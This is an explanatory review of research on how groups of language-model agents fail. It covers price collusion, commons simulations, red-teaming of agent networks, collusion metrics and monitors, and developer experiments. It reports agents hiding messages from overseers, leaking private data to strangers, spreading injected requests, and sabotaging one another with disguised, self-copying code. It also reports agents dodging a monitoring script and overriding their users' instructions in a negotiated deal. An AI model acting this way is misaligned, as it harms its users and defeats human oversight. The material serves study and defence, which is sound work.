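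Competition between prompts might limit the damage. When two firms used different prompts, the one with the second prompt charged less and earned more. Firms would therefore have a reason to switch to the second prompt, although prices stayed above the competitive level even when both used it. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is much simpler than a real one. But the slow training that made Q-learning impractical is no longer an obstacle, and they report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

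### Sharing a lake

In the pricing experiments, the agents' restraint cost customers money, but restraint can also benefit everyone, as when people who fish in the same lake leave enough fish to breed. Piatti, Jin and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language-model agents could show this kind of restraint (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024).

Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch. The simulation then makes every catch public, the agents discuss it in ordinary language, and the remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100. If fewer than five tons remain, the stock collapses for good. Two other versions of the game use the same arithmetic, one with grass for sheep and the other with clean water in a river that factories pollute.

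The agents can take a combined 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 each, indefinitely. Taking slightly more quickly depletes the stock. If each takes 12 tons, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. Catching another 60 tons leaves 20, which grow back to only 40, so the agents cannot catch 60 tons in the third month.

Piatti and colleagues tested models available in 2024 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen series. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasted the full 12 months. GPT-4o had the highest, at 53.3%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo at 40%, Qwen-110B at 20% and GPT-4 at 6.7%. The resource never lasted the year with the other eight models in the main comparison, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and with most of them it collapsed in the first month or soon after. Each model had only 15 runs, five for each version of the game,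 so GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3 Opus was one run.

Communication reduced overuse considerably. When the researchers removed the discussion phase for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs, the agents overused the resource by 22% compared with agents that could talk. Most conversations settled on a catch at or below the sustainable limit. About 54% of remarks were negotiation, 45% were exchanges of information, and 1% were excuses or punishment. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4-turbo classified the remarks, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with its detailed labels 72% of the time.

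These agents therefore limited their catches mostly by agreement, whereas the Q-learning programs had relied on punishment. Agents that can persuade one another to catch less fish can presumably also persuade one another to charge higher prices, as a cartel does. A test that measures only how well agents cooperate would count both as successes.

The agreements were also fragile. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a sustainable practice before a fifth joined them with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one run the newcomer made a large first catch, then took less after discussions with the others, but the group did not always get it to cut back.

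### Greed or poor arithmetic?

Many of the agents probably failed to work out the consequences of their catches, so a collapsed lake is not clear evidence that they were selfish. When Piatti and colleagues asked each model to choose a sustainable catch on its own, even the best chose correctly no more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource alive longer, but the correlation depends heavily on the few models whose resource did not collapse almost immediately.

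The researchers also applied the moral question "What if everybody does that?" by adding a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Average survival rose by four months. Piatti and colleagues attribute this to moral reasoning, which they call universalisation. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which many could not calculate. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) uses the same wording, including the number. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving agents only the moral question or only the number.

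GovSim is still used, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). But the survival rates above come from models from 2024 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to how current agents would share a resource. If poor arithmetic caused most of the collapses, newer models should do much better, and their remaining failures would be better evidence of greed.

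### A taxonomy of failures

By early 2025 there were enough experiments of this kind for Hammond and colleagues to organise them into a taxonomy for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems. They classified failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways of pursuing it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Each would have done well among drivers who followed its own rules, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

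Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that is worse than necessary for at least one of them. GovSim is an example because every agent tries to catch fish, but all of them lose if the fish run out. Hammond and colleagues also cite military simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which language models controlled eight countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available.

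Collusion can take the form of high prices, as in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, or hidden messages. In a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues, one model had to hide a message in ordinary-looking text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18%, and the much older GPT-2 not at all. The researchers had assigned this task, so the result measures capability, not how often models would hide messages unprompted.

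The taxonomy adds seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these failures. Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something another doesn't, and problems of commitment and trust arise when agents cannot make believable promises. Network effects let a small change in one agent or connection alter the behaviour of the entire group. Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops like the one that drove up the price of the biology textbook. Selection pressures arise when training or customers favour agents with undesirable habits. Emergent agency means abilities or goals that appear only in the group, and multi-agent security covers the new kinds of attack that groups make possible.

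The last two factors matter for safeguards that judge each request separately, because harmful work can be divided into parts that each look harmless. Anthropic disclosed one such case, the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

### Failures inside one organisation

Hammond and colleagues cover agents with different owners and conflicting interests. In July 2025 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, which deals with the simpler case where one organisation controls every agent. Its example is a company where one agent processes new employees, another gives them computer accounts and a third sets up their pay.

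The institute lists six ways such a system can fail. Errors can cascade from one agent to the next. Agents can misread one another, lose information or get stuck in conversational loops. Agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input, which the institute calls monoculture collapse. Agents can also agree with one another's mistakes instead of checking them. They can make wrong assumptions about what other agents know and want. Finally, agents with different tasks can each act sensibly and still produce a poor result for the company.

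Only the last of these depends on a difference in goals, so it corresponds to conflict in the Hammond taxonomy. The others can occur among agents with the same goals. The list omits collusion because the institute judged that most risks to organisations at the time came from unreliable agents rather than capable, deceptive ones. Records of real systems partly support this emphasis. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a collection by Cemri and colleagues (2025) of more than 1,600 annotated records from seven multi-agent frameworks. The collection's 14 failure modes fall into three groups: poor specification or design, misalignment between agents, and problems with checking or ending a task.

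Of the two taxonomies, the institute's is the better starting point for a company that connects its personnel and payroll agents, because such a company will probably lose more to garbled messages than to collusion. But the institute's taxonomy omits collusion, which is a serious gap for anyone testing highly capable agents, because agents with the same owner can still cooperate in ways the owner would forbid.

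To analyse these risks, the Gradient Institute recommends staged testing, in which an organisation allows more potential harm only gradually, as evidence accumulates. The company in the example might start with a simulation of invented employees, then involve a few real employees with a person approving every step, and only then let the agents work alone. At each stage it would combine evidence such as simulations, records of actual behaviour, comparisons with a baseline and red-teaming, because each has different weaknesses.

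The institute particularly stresses validity, which includes whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. This is difficult to establish in GovSim, for example, because a low survival rate could reflect selfishness or bad arithmetic. Staged testing also relies on the early stages being harmless. A simulation limits the damage only if the agents cannot get out of it, so the barrier around the test needs checking as carefully as the agents.

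### Predictions on record by the end of 2025

The warnings published by the end of 2025 gave no dates or probabilities, but they were specific enough to compare with later events. Several concerned collusion. In 2020, the economist Timo Klein suggested that advances in AI might remove the need for long training sooner than expected, and Fish and colleagues regard their experiments as confirming this. Hammond and colleagues predicted in 2025 that agents could learn to collude without their developers intending it, because collusion is profitable, and that the risk would probably grow as firms used more advanced agents in markets. The simulations already supported the prediction that agents could learn to collude unintentionally, but evidence from real businesses, or from agents with more ways to communicate, would be a stronger test.

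Hammond and colleagues also warned that models might secretly learn to hide messages in innocent-looking text. This is narrower than a prediction that agents will communicate without permission, which would also cover agents leaving one another plain English notes in a shared folder. The difference matters for detection because a monitor that looks in the right place can read plain notes.

Another prediction was that several agents might work together to overcome their individual safeguards. Hammond and colleagues were especially concerned about safety methods in which one AI system checks another, since these may fail if the two cooperate. An incident in which many agents broke a rule together would support the general prediction, but it would support the concern about oversight only if the checking agent helped conceal what the others had done.

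It is harder to test their warning that a group of agents could have dangerous capabilities or goals that no member has alone, because investigators would need to compare the group with agents that cannot communicate.

The Gradient Institute warned of more ordinary failures, in which similar agents fail together or groups agree on a falsehood. It acknowledged that the balance between unreliability and deception could change as models became more capable.

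Hammond and colleagues also expected miscoordination to decline as AI improved, because better agents would communicate and understand one another better, but they thought conflict and collusion might get worse. Experiments up to 2025 gave mixed support. More capable models hid messages more successfully, but they also preserved the lake for longer, which goes against the idea that conflict might get worse.

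## Red-teaming and auditing agent networks, late 2025 to mid-2026

By the end of 2025, researchers had predicted many ways in which groups of language-model agents could fail, but they had mostly tested agents in small simulated games. Over the following months, some looked for group behaviour by giving agents email accounts, files and message boards and trying to provoke failures in a live network. Others gave agents a controlled task and measured whether they coordinated. Unlike provocation, a controlled task produces rates that researchers can compare, but only for the behaviour they chose to measure.

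### Two weeks with six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a red-teaming exercise from February 2026. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, long-term memory and messaging services. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord, where it could talk to its owner, other people and, in some cases, other agents. The agents could run commands on their machines and edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

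The resulting eleven case studies mostly concern whom the agents obeyed. An agent called Ash gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. Ash also wiped its own email program to protect a secret that a visitor had told it, but the message containing the secret remained in the online mailbox. An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed the whole email that contained it.

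A tester could have found most of these failures with one agent and a few people. The looping experiments come closer to group behaviour. A researcher asked two agents to keep replying to each other, and they did so for about an hour before stopping on their own. In that time they designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, although the researcher had opened the conversation with a question about coordination.

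The idea for this experiment came from a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, thought they were stuck in an endless loop, panicked, and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. Anyone investigating apparent self-organisation therefore needs a record of human prompts as well as the agents' messages to one another.

The agents also resisted some attacks. When a researcher changed a display name to match the owner's, Ash checked the permanent user number and refused to cooperate. The same trick worked in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt. Another researcher accused Ash of violating people's privacy and demanded larger and larger concessions. Ash deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server, but it refused to erase its entire memory. Shapira and colleagues report that agents recognised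 one attempt at manipulation and refused a stranger's request to browse their configuration files.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often these failures occur. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to let strangers talk to agents directly, so owners who follow it should see fewer failures. The exercise is weak evidence about what agents do when left alone, because people initiated most of the agents' actions and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act autonomously.

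### Attacks on a network of over 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a larger network, an internal platform where over 100 agents each represented a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated each of them every few minutes. They could post in a public forum, vote on posts, send private messages, trade goods and transfer money. By the time of the tests, they had accumulated reputations and weeks of conversations.

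The testers found four kinds of network-level failure, the simplest of which was propagation. They sent one agent a message that asked for private data and told it to pass the request on. All six agents in the test group disclosed data and forwarded the message, which circulated for more than twelve minutes until the agents reached their activity limits. This used more than 100 language model calls, at the expense of the people the agents represented.

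The testers also produced what Microsoft Research calls amplification. They got one agent to post a false accusation against another and prompted a few others to support it. The post attracted 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented further evidence, and one that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

In trust capture, an attacker controls the sources that a cautious agent uses to check a claim. The testers created several false identities that vouched for one another. Many agents accepted this as confirmation and disclosed information about their private conversations. Others refused, and one explained that agreement among several identities did not prove they could be trusted.

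The testers also persuaded one agent to collect sensitive personal details from another, including a medical schedule, and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions, so the second had no sign that an attacker was involved. An investigator could find the attacker only by tracing messages across the whole network.

Microsoft Research argues that testing agents in isolation could not reproduce these failures. This is true of the 299-comment thread, which required many agents, but less true of propagation. A tester could send a single agent the same message and observe that it discloses data and contacts someone else. If every agent does this, a chain is easy to predict. The larger test also shows how long the chain lasts and where it goes.

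Some agents also adapted in unanticipated but useful ways, developing defences without being told to. One began to warn others about suspicious content, although it had been told only in general terms to protect its principal's private data. Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had previously succeeded.

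The echoed wording suggests that the manifesto influenced the agents, but Microsoft Research gives no figures for attack success before and after it, and had no similar network without a manifesto to compare it with. The agents' discussion of earlier attacks also changed how they responded to later ones, so a low success rate late in a red-teaming exercise might not apply to a network that nobody has attacked yet. The manifesto and the false accusation both spread because popular posts attract attention, so a platform that slows rumours will probably slow warnings as well.

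### Measuring collusion with regret

In both exercises, people provoked the agents and then described what happened. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead measured collusion among agents that were supposed to work as a team. In one of their three tasks, each agent represented a software engineer and chose a piece of work from a shared list. In another, agents ran hospital departments while another agent distributed supplies. In the third, agents scheduled meetings. The agents discussed their plans over several rounds before acting.

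Each task has a formula that turns the agents' choices into a team score, and regret is the best possible score minus the actual one. If the best possible score is 10 and the team gets 7, its regret is 3. Regret measures how many points the team lost, but not why. The table shows two ways four agents, A to D, could lose the same three points.

| | A | B | C | D | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
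| Best plan | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Confusion | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 7 | 3 |
| Collusion by A and B | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 3 |

Confusion leaves everyone worse off than under the best plan, whereas under collusion A and B earn 6 between them instead of 5, and C and D earn 1 instead of 5. Detecting collusion therefore also requires checking whether a subgroup gained. Zero regret would not rule out collusion either, because two plans can be equally good for the team while one favours A and B.

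Nakamura and colleagues measure a subgroup's gain by calculating regret for each agent separately. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition advantage is then

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected subgroup.

Suppose each agent in the confused team could have earned 0.75 more by choosing a different task. The advantage of A and B is then 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. In the colluding team, suppose A and B could not have done better, but C and D could each have earned 2 more if A and B had not talked them into poor choices. The advantage of A and B is then 2 − 0 = 2.

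This definition can miss gains that A and B make at the others' expense. If A and B took the best tasks, and C and D did as well as they could with the rest, C and D would have no regret, because the calculation holds the choices of A and B fixed, so the best tasks count as unavailable. The coalition advantage would then be zero.

Investigators must also know which agents to suspect. Nakamura and colleagues knew because they had created the subgroup. The roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages in July 2026 form about 719,000 possible pairs, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 36,000 of those pairs by chance.

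Comparing a team with the best possible result can also exaggerate collusion, since honest agents make mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the team with what the same agents achieve in ordinary operation. If the team in the table usually scores 8, only one of the three lost points could be due to collusion.

### A private channel between ordinary agents

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested what happens when two agents on a team can talk privately. They ran 19 models on ten random versions of a task, with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. They did not hint that the pair should collude, and they presented the private channel the same way as the public one. If the pair still began to favour itself, they called this unprompted collusion. In a separate condition, they told the pair to maximise its own combined reward.

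According to the abstract, most models show a propensity to collude in this test. With the private channel and no prompting, the coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models. But the researchers counted any increase, however small. If chance alone made each model's advantage equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for 11 or more of the 19 about a third of the time.

A better test in the appendix averages the change across all the models. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). Zero is well within that range, so the experiment did not detect a gain from the agents' actions.

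The private channel did change the agents' conversations. A language model scored each conversation for collusion from 0 to 5, and the channel raised the average score by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the channel reliably produced collusive talk but no reliable gain. Even the talk may have been fairly innocent. In one example from the paper, an agent privately tells another which task it is claiming and suggests they avoid duplicating work. In the scoring guide, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation.

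It is also unclear whether secrecy caused the change. Agents with a private channel had both more privacy and more opportunity to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. An extra channel that everyone could read would have made a useful comparison.

One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did seem to gain. In an extended test with 50 versions of the task instead of ten, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they picked the model for its already high advantage in the main experiment. Larger models tended to collude less in their actions than smaller ones. If that pattern holds, it goes against Hammond and colleagues' concern that collusion might get worse as models improve, but the experiment detected no average effect, so it is weak evidence for either view.

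The gap between words and actions also appeared when agents were instructed to collude. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then often choose actions that don't benefit them. Agents running on Kimi K2 Instruct, an earlier Moonshot model, gained little even when the colluding pair chose first. They had better options but didn't take them. Across the 19 models, changes in the conversation score had a weak, statistically insignificant correlation with changes in the coalition advantage.

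A monitor that reads only messages could therefore raise an alarm about agents that do no harm and miss agents that gain an advantage without discussing it. Reading messages is still worthwhile. In a test with agents told to collude, a monitor read the private channel and reported any coalition on the public one. The average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs.

### Model judges and agents that drift from their roles

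The conversation scores depend on a language model's judgement, so Nakamura and colleagues compared them with human ratings. Three people rated 36 conversations using three scoring guides. With the simplest guide, which asked whether collusion had occurred, the model's ranking of the conversations agreed with the human consensus almost as well as an individual person's did (0.63 compared with 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a guide about attempts to tamper with other agents' decisions, agreement was 0.42 for the model and 0.66 for an individual person. With only 36 conversations, even that difference could be due to chance.

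The people also disagreed with each other, especially about whether agents were planning to deceive or manipulate others. Part of the difficulty is therefore that collusion has no sharp boundary, and a better judge model would not fix that. The choice of judge model still matters, because a smaller one gave lower scores and made collusive talk look less common.

Agents assigned a role in an experiment may also fail to play it. Nakamura and colleagues distinguish the degree of collusion their instructions specify from the degree the agents show. In the hospital task, they told some department agents to sabotage the team even at their own expense. Those running on GPT models raised the team's regret to between 0.13 and 0.20, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result, while those running on Kimi K2 Instruct raised it to only 0.07. A hospital using Kimi agents may be able to withstand sabotage,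 or the saboteurs may have made little effort or been incompetent. More aggressive instructions do not necessarily make collusion more effective. In one comparison, telling a pair of agents to maximise its combined reward gave it a larger advantage than urging it to deceive and manipulate.

Researchers testing whether a team of agents can withstand sabotage should first check that the agent assigned to sabotage the team is actually attempting it. They should also check that agents told to be cautious remain so, since they may become careless over a long task.

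### Information that only the group carries

Measuring regret requires a formula for the team's success and a suspected subgroup. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a test that needs neither a suspected subgroup nor a definition of harm. It checks whether a group's behaviour contains information that its individual members' behaviour does not.

For example, a staircase light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, seeing one doesn't help predict whether the light is on, but seeing both is enough to know. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Each switch alone provides 0 bits about the light and the two together provide 1, so the pair provides 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit of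 synergy, meaning information that neither switch provides alone.

Now suppose a rod connects the switches so that they always move together, and the light is on when both are up. Each switch alone provides the full bit, and the two together still provide only one, so the information is redundant. The same subtraction gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

Riedl looked for synergy in a guessing game. Each of ten agents proposes a number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can easily fail if they all use the same strategy. If the target is 105 and every agent guesses 10, the total of 100 is too low. If they all then guess 11, the total of 110 is too high. They succeed if five guess 11 and five stay at 10, so they need to behave differently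 without arranging it.

One of Riedl's measures applies the subtraction to the group's error, which is its total minus the target:

synergy score = I(error now; error next round) − sum of I(one agent's guess now; error next round).

Here I(x; y) is the number of bits that x provides about y, and the sum covers all ten agents. A positive score means the group's error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate contributions can explain. A negative score does not rule out synergy, because redundancy between the agents also lowers the score, as in the example of the connected switches.

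Random data can also produce positive scores, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its record. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time, which preserved each agent's own pattern but disrupted its alignment with the others.

The main experiment used 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, divided equally among three sets of instructions. The first contained only the rules, the second also gave each agent an invented personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. In the main comparison with shuffled data, only about 3.5% of groups had scores that were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. But when Riedl combined the evidence from all the groups, the result was highly significant. This is possible because a tendency too slight to detect in any one group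 can become clear across hundreds. The finding is good evidence that such groups tend to show synergy, but an investigator could not have used the test to determine whether a particular group was coordinating.

Synergy does not mean that agents are working towards a goal. Groups given only the rules showed synergy, but little alignment among their agents. Sets of three agents reliably predicted the next error only in groups instructed to think about others. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but groups with both did better, which Riedl interprets as different roles combined with a shared aim. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses these results to argue for information decomposition tests whenever researchers attribute a group's success to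 more than the sum of its parts.

The test comes from a single game and mostly examines pairs of agents, so it can miss patterns among three or more. It also doesn't distinguish harmful coordination from useful coordination, so a cartel and a good surgical team might both score highly. But the experiment shows that agents can become coordinated through shared feedback alone, so blocking every message between them would not necessarily keep their behaviour independent.

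### Frequencies from small experiments

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* claims that harmful coordination arises frequently. The researchers fixed the rules of each simulation and defined failure beforehand, so they could not choose a convenient definition after seeing the results. But estimating how often such behaviour occurs requires repeating an experiment many times, and the number of runs was small.

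In the price experiment, three agents sold identical goods that cost 10 to supply. In each of ten rounds, they set prices and could message one another, and the seller with the lowest price won the sale. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed high, with 15 as the threshold. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the instructions also gave the sellers a patient, reward-seeking personality.

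*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that the agents' personality affects how often they collude. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Of the ten runs with long-term advice, three were collusive, and all three were among the five with the added personality. If personality had no effect, this would still happen one time in twelve. The experiment also measured only prices. It did not force a price cut, as was done with the Q-learning programs, so it cannot show whether the sellers would have punished a competitor that undercut them.

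Another experiment had three agents, A, B and C, queueing for 20 hours of cheap computing time. Each needed ten hours, in two stages. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, A moved C to the front, and in four of six, C later did the same for A. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to finish while B could not. A never helped B, but B was already next in the queue, so helping it would have changed nothing. C's return of the favour is better evidence of an alliance, and in some runs the agents described it as one. When each move cost $80, the alliance was temporary.

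The researchers had chosen rules that made this alliance profitable and had written the sellers' patient personality. Artificial conditions like these can show that agents find a harmful strategy without being told to look for one, but not how often companies will create similar conditions by accident. *Agentic Microphysics* identifies validation as the central methodological problem for simulations with language-model agents. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Nakamura and colleagues modelled realistic work to try to reduce this risk, which they did not measure.

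### What a clean record can show

A test that finds no failures can still be compatible with a worrying failure rate. Suppose that each run of a system has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

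(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 runs, this gives p ≈ 0.00994, or about 1%. A system that fails once in a hundred runs would pass a 300-run test about one time in twenty. If it were then used 10,000 times a day, it would be expected to fail around 100 times a day. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 clean runs.

With fewer runs, the limit is much higher. The five price runs without collusion are compatible with a collusion rate of up to 45%. In one Colosseum experiment, agents accepted a false claim about a colleague's availability in eight of 40 cases, but in none of 40 when they could check the colleague's real availability. The check clearly helped, but the rate with the check could still be as high as 7%.

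The formula assumes independent runs. Repeated tests on Microsoft's platform would not be independent, because the agents remembered earlier attacks and discussed them. Testers also cannot count each agent in a group as a separate run. If 1,200 agents can exchange messages, one test of the whole group is one run, and a single clean run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

Hundreds of runs are affordable when groups are small and tasks are short. The Colosseum experiments cost about $2,000 in total. Testing large groups that work for days is much more expensive, and model developers are probably in the best position to do it. Some of them report group experiments in their system cards.

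## Developers' experiments with groups of their own models, 2026

AI developers can run a group of their own models hundreds of times and read everything the agents write. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on 13 August 2026, describes a series of such experiments with the company's Claude models. Sonnet and Opus are two lines of Claude model, and a higher number means a newer version. Mythos is a more capable line with restricted access, and Fable is the same model as Mythos with stricter safeguards.

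### Three agents and one program

Anthropic based one experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It gave three copies of one model a virtual machine each and told them to convert a Python program on a fourth machine, each into a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Each copy started with no information about the others. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model it tested.

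The agents, whichever model they ran on, quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Their situation resembled that of three decorators hired by different members of a household to paint the same room in different colours. A decorator who found the walls repainted would probably ask whether there had been a mix-up.

Anthropic had asked the agents only for a conversion, but they disabled one another's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Some of this code could copy itself. An agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. One running on Opus 4.8 gave its attack script a harmless-looking name with a random ending to make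 it harder for the others to find and stop.

Anthropic classified the runs by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, typically by revoking the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up, or all three agreed to a truce. The rest ended without a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a resolution. Anthropic says the older models got these results because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes to one another, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene.

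A high truce rate can include runs in which agents behaved badly first. In some Mythos runs counted as truces, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic warns that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action faster. It does not report what share of runs involved sabotage, which would matter more to the owner of the fourth machine than how the fight ended.

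A truce can also go against users' wishes. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to decide which programming language performed best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and its reasoning included a reminder not to be seen as "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions. The agents resolved the conflict peacefully, but the decision belonged to the people who had given the conflicting orders. It would be useful to count such deals separately from truces in which the agents stop and ask a person.

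### Copies that act alike

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war would only destroy everyone's margin, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

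When Anthropic removed all direct communication between the agents, they still used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but the evidence is weaker. Competing sellers with identical costs should also end up charging the same price, close to 10. Anthropic doesn't report how far prices stayed above 10, or whether the agents punished undercutting as the pricing programs of 2020 did.

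The company links collusion to its agents' broader tendency to act alike. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of a shared project the same name. In another, agents free to choose any subject repeatedly wrote stories called "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Similarity can also undermine cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it, the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another simultaneously.

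The most wasteful example involved a computer system that could process only a limited number of jobs. Agents with no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500. Asking often is sensible for a single agent but works very badly when the whole group does it. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these copies, because they will have different histories and often different developers, but still to behave more alike than people would.

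### Misplaced trust

Copies of a model may also share a tendency to believe what they read. To test this, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could notice that one scout kept contradicting the others. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

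Another experiment tested whether agents would listen to another agent that knew something they didn't. In an invented example, four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same two facts in favour of Anna, and each also knows a different fact in favour of Ben. Each agent alone has more reasons to hire Anna, but together they have four reasons to hire Ben and only two to hire Anna. They will choose correctly only if each agent shares the fact that only it knows and the others take that fact seriously.

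Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of 400 such episodes. Groups running on the other models did so in 17–36%, worse than a coin toss, because the facts that all members knew favored the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups' errors came from failing to pool information rather than from weighing it poorly.

An agent that distrusted everyone would catch the lying scout in the first test but dismiss the colleague with the decisive fact in the second. Anthropic therefore argues that making agents more sceptical in general would fix one problem but worsen the other. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that models can learn when to trust. But the lying scout was a fixed script, and a real adversary could change its story after being caught or recruit a second scout to support it.

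### A joint search for software flaws

Anthropic also tested whether agents could find more security flaws by working together. It gave 45 agents a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to search 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code.

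With Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens (small pieces of text), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. The group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 in its first 6.5 million tokens, about three times as many as the independent agents.

This comparison still gives the group an advantage, because Anthropic confined the independent agents to the core code, while about half of the group's discoveries were outside it. Within the core code, the group's rate was about 32 flaws per 6.5 million tokens, compared with 21 for the independent agents. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this measure, which seems fair, since a difference of that size between two runs could easily be due to chance.

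The methods mostly found different flaws, with only 12 in common, so a company with enough money would benefit from using both. Agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that this approach will eventually prove better. However, the group had two advantages, because its agents could talk to each other and search wherever they liked. A trial with independent agents that could also search anywhere would show how much the talking contributed.

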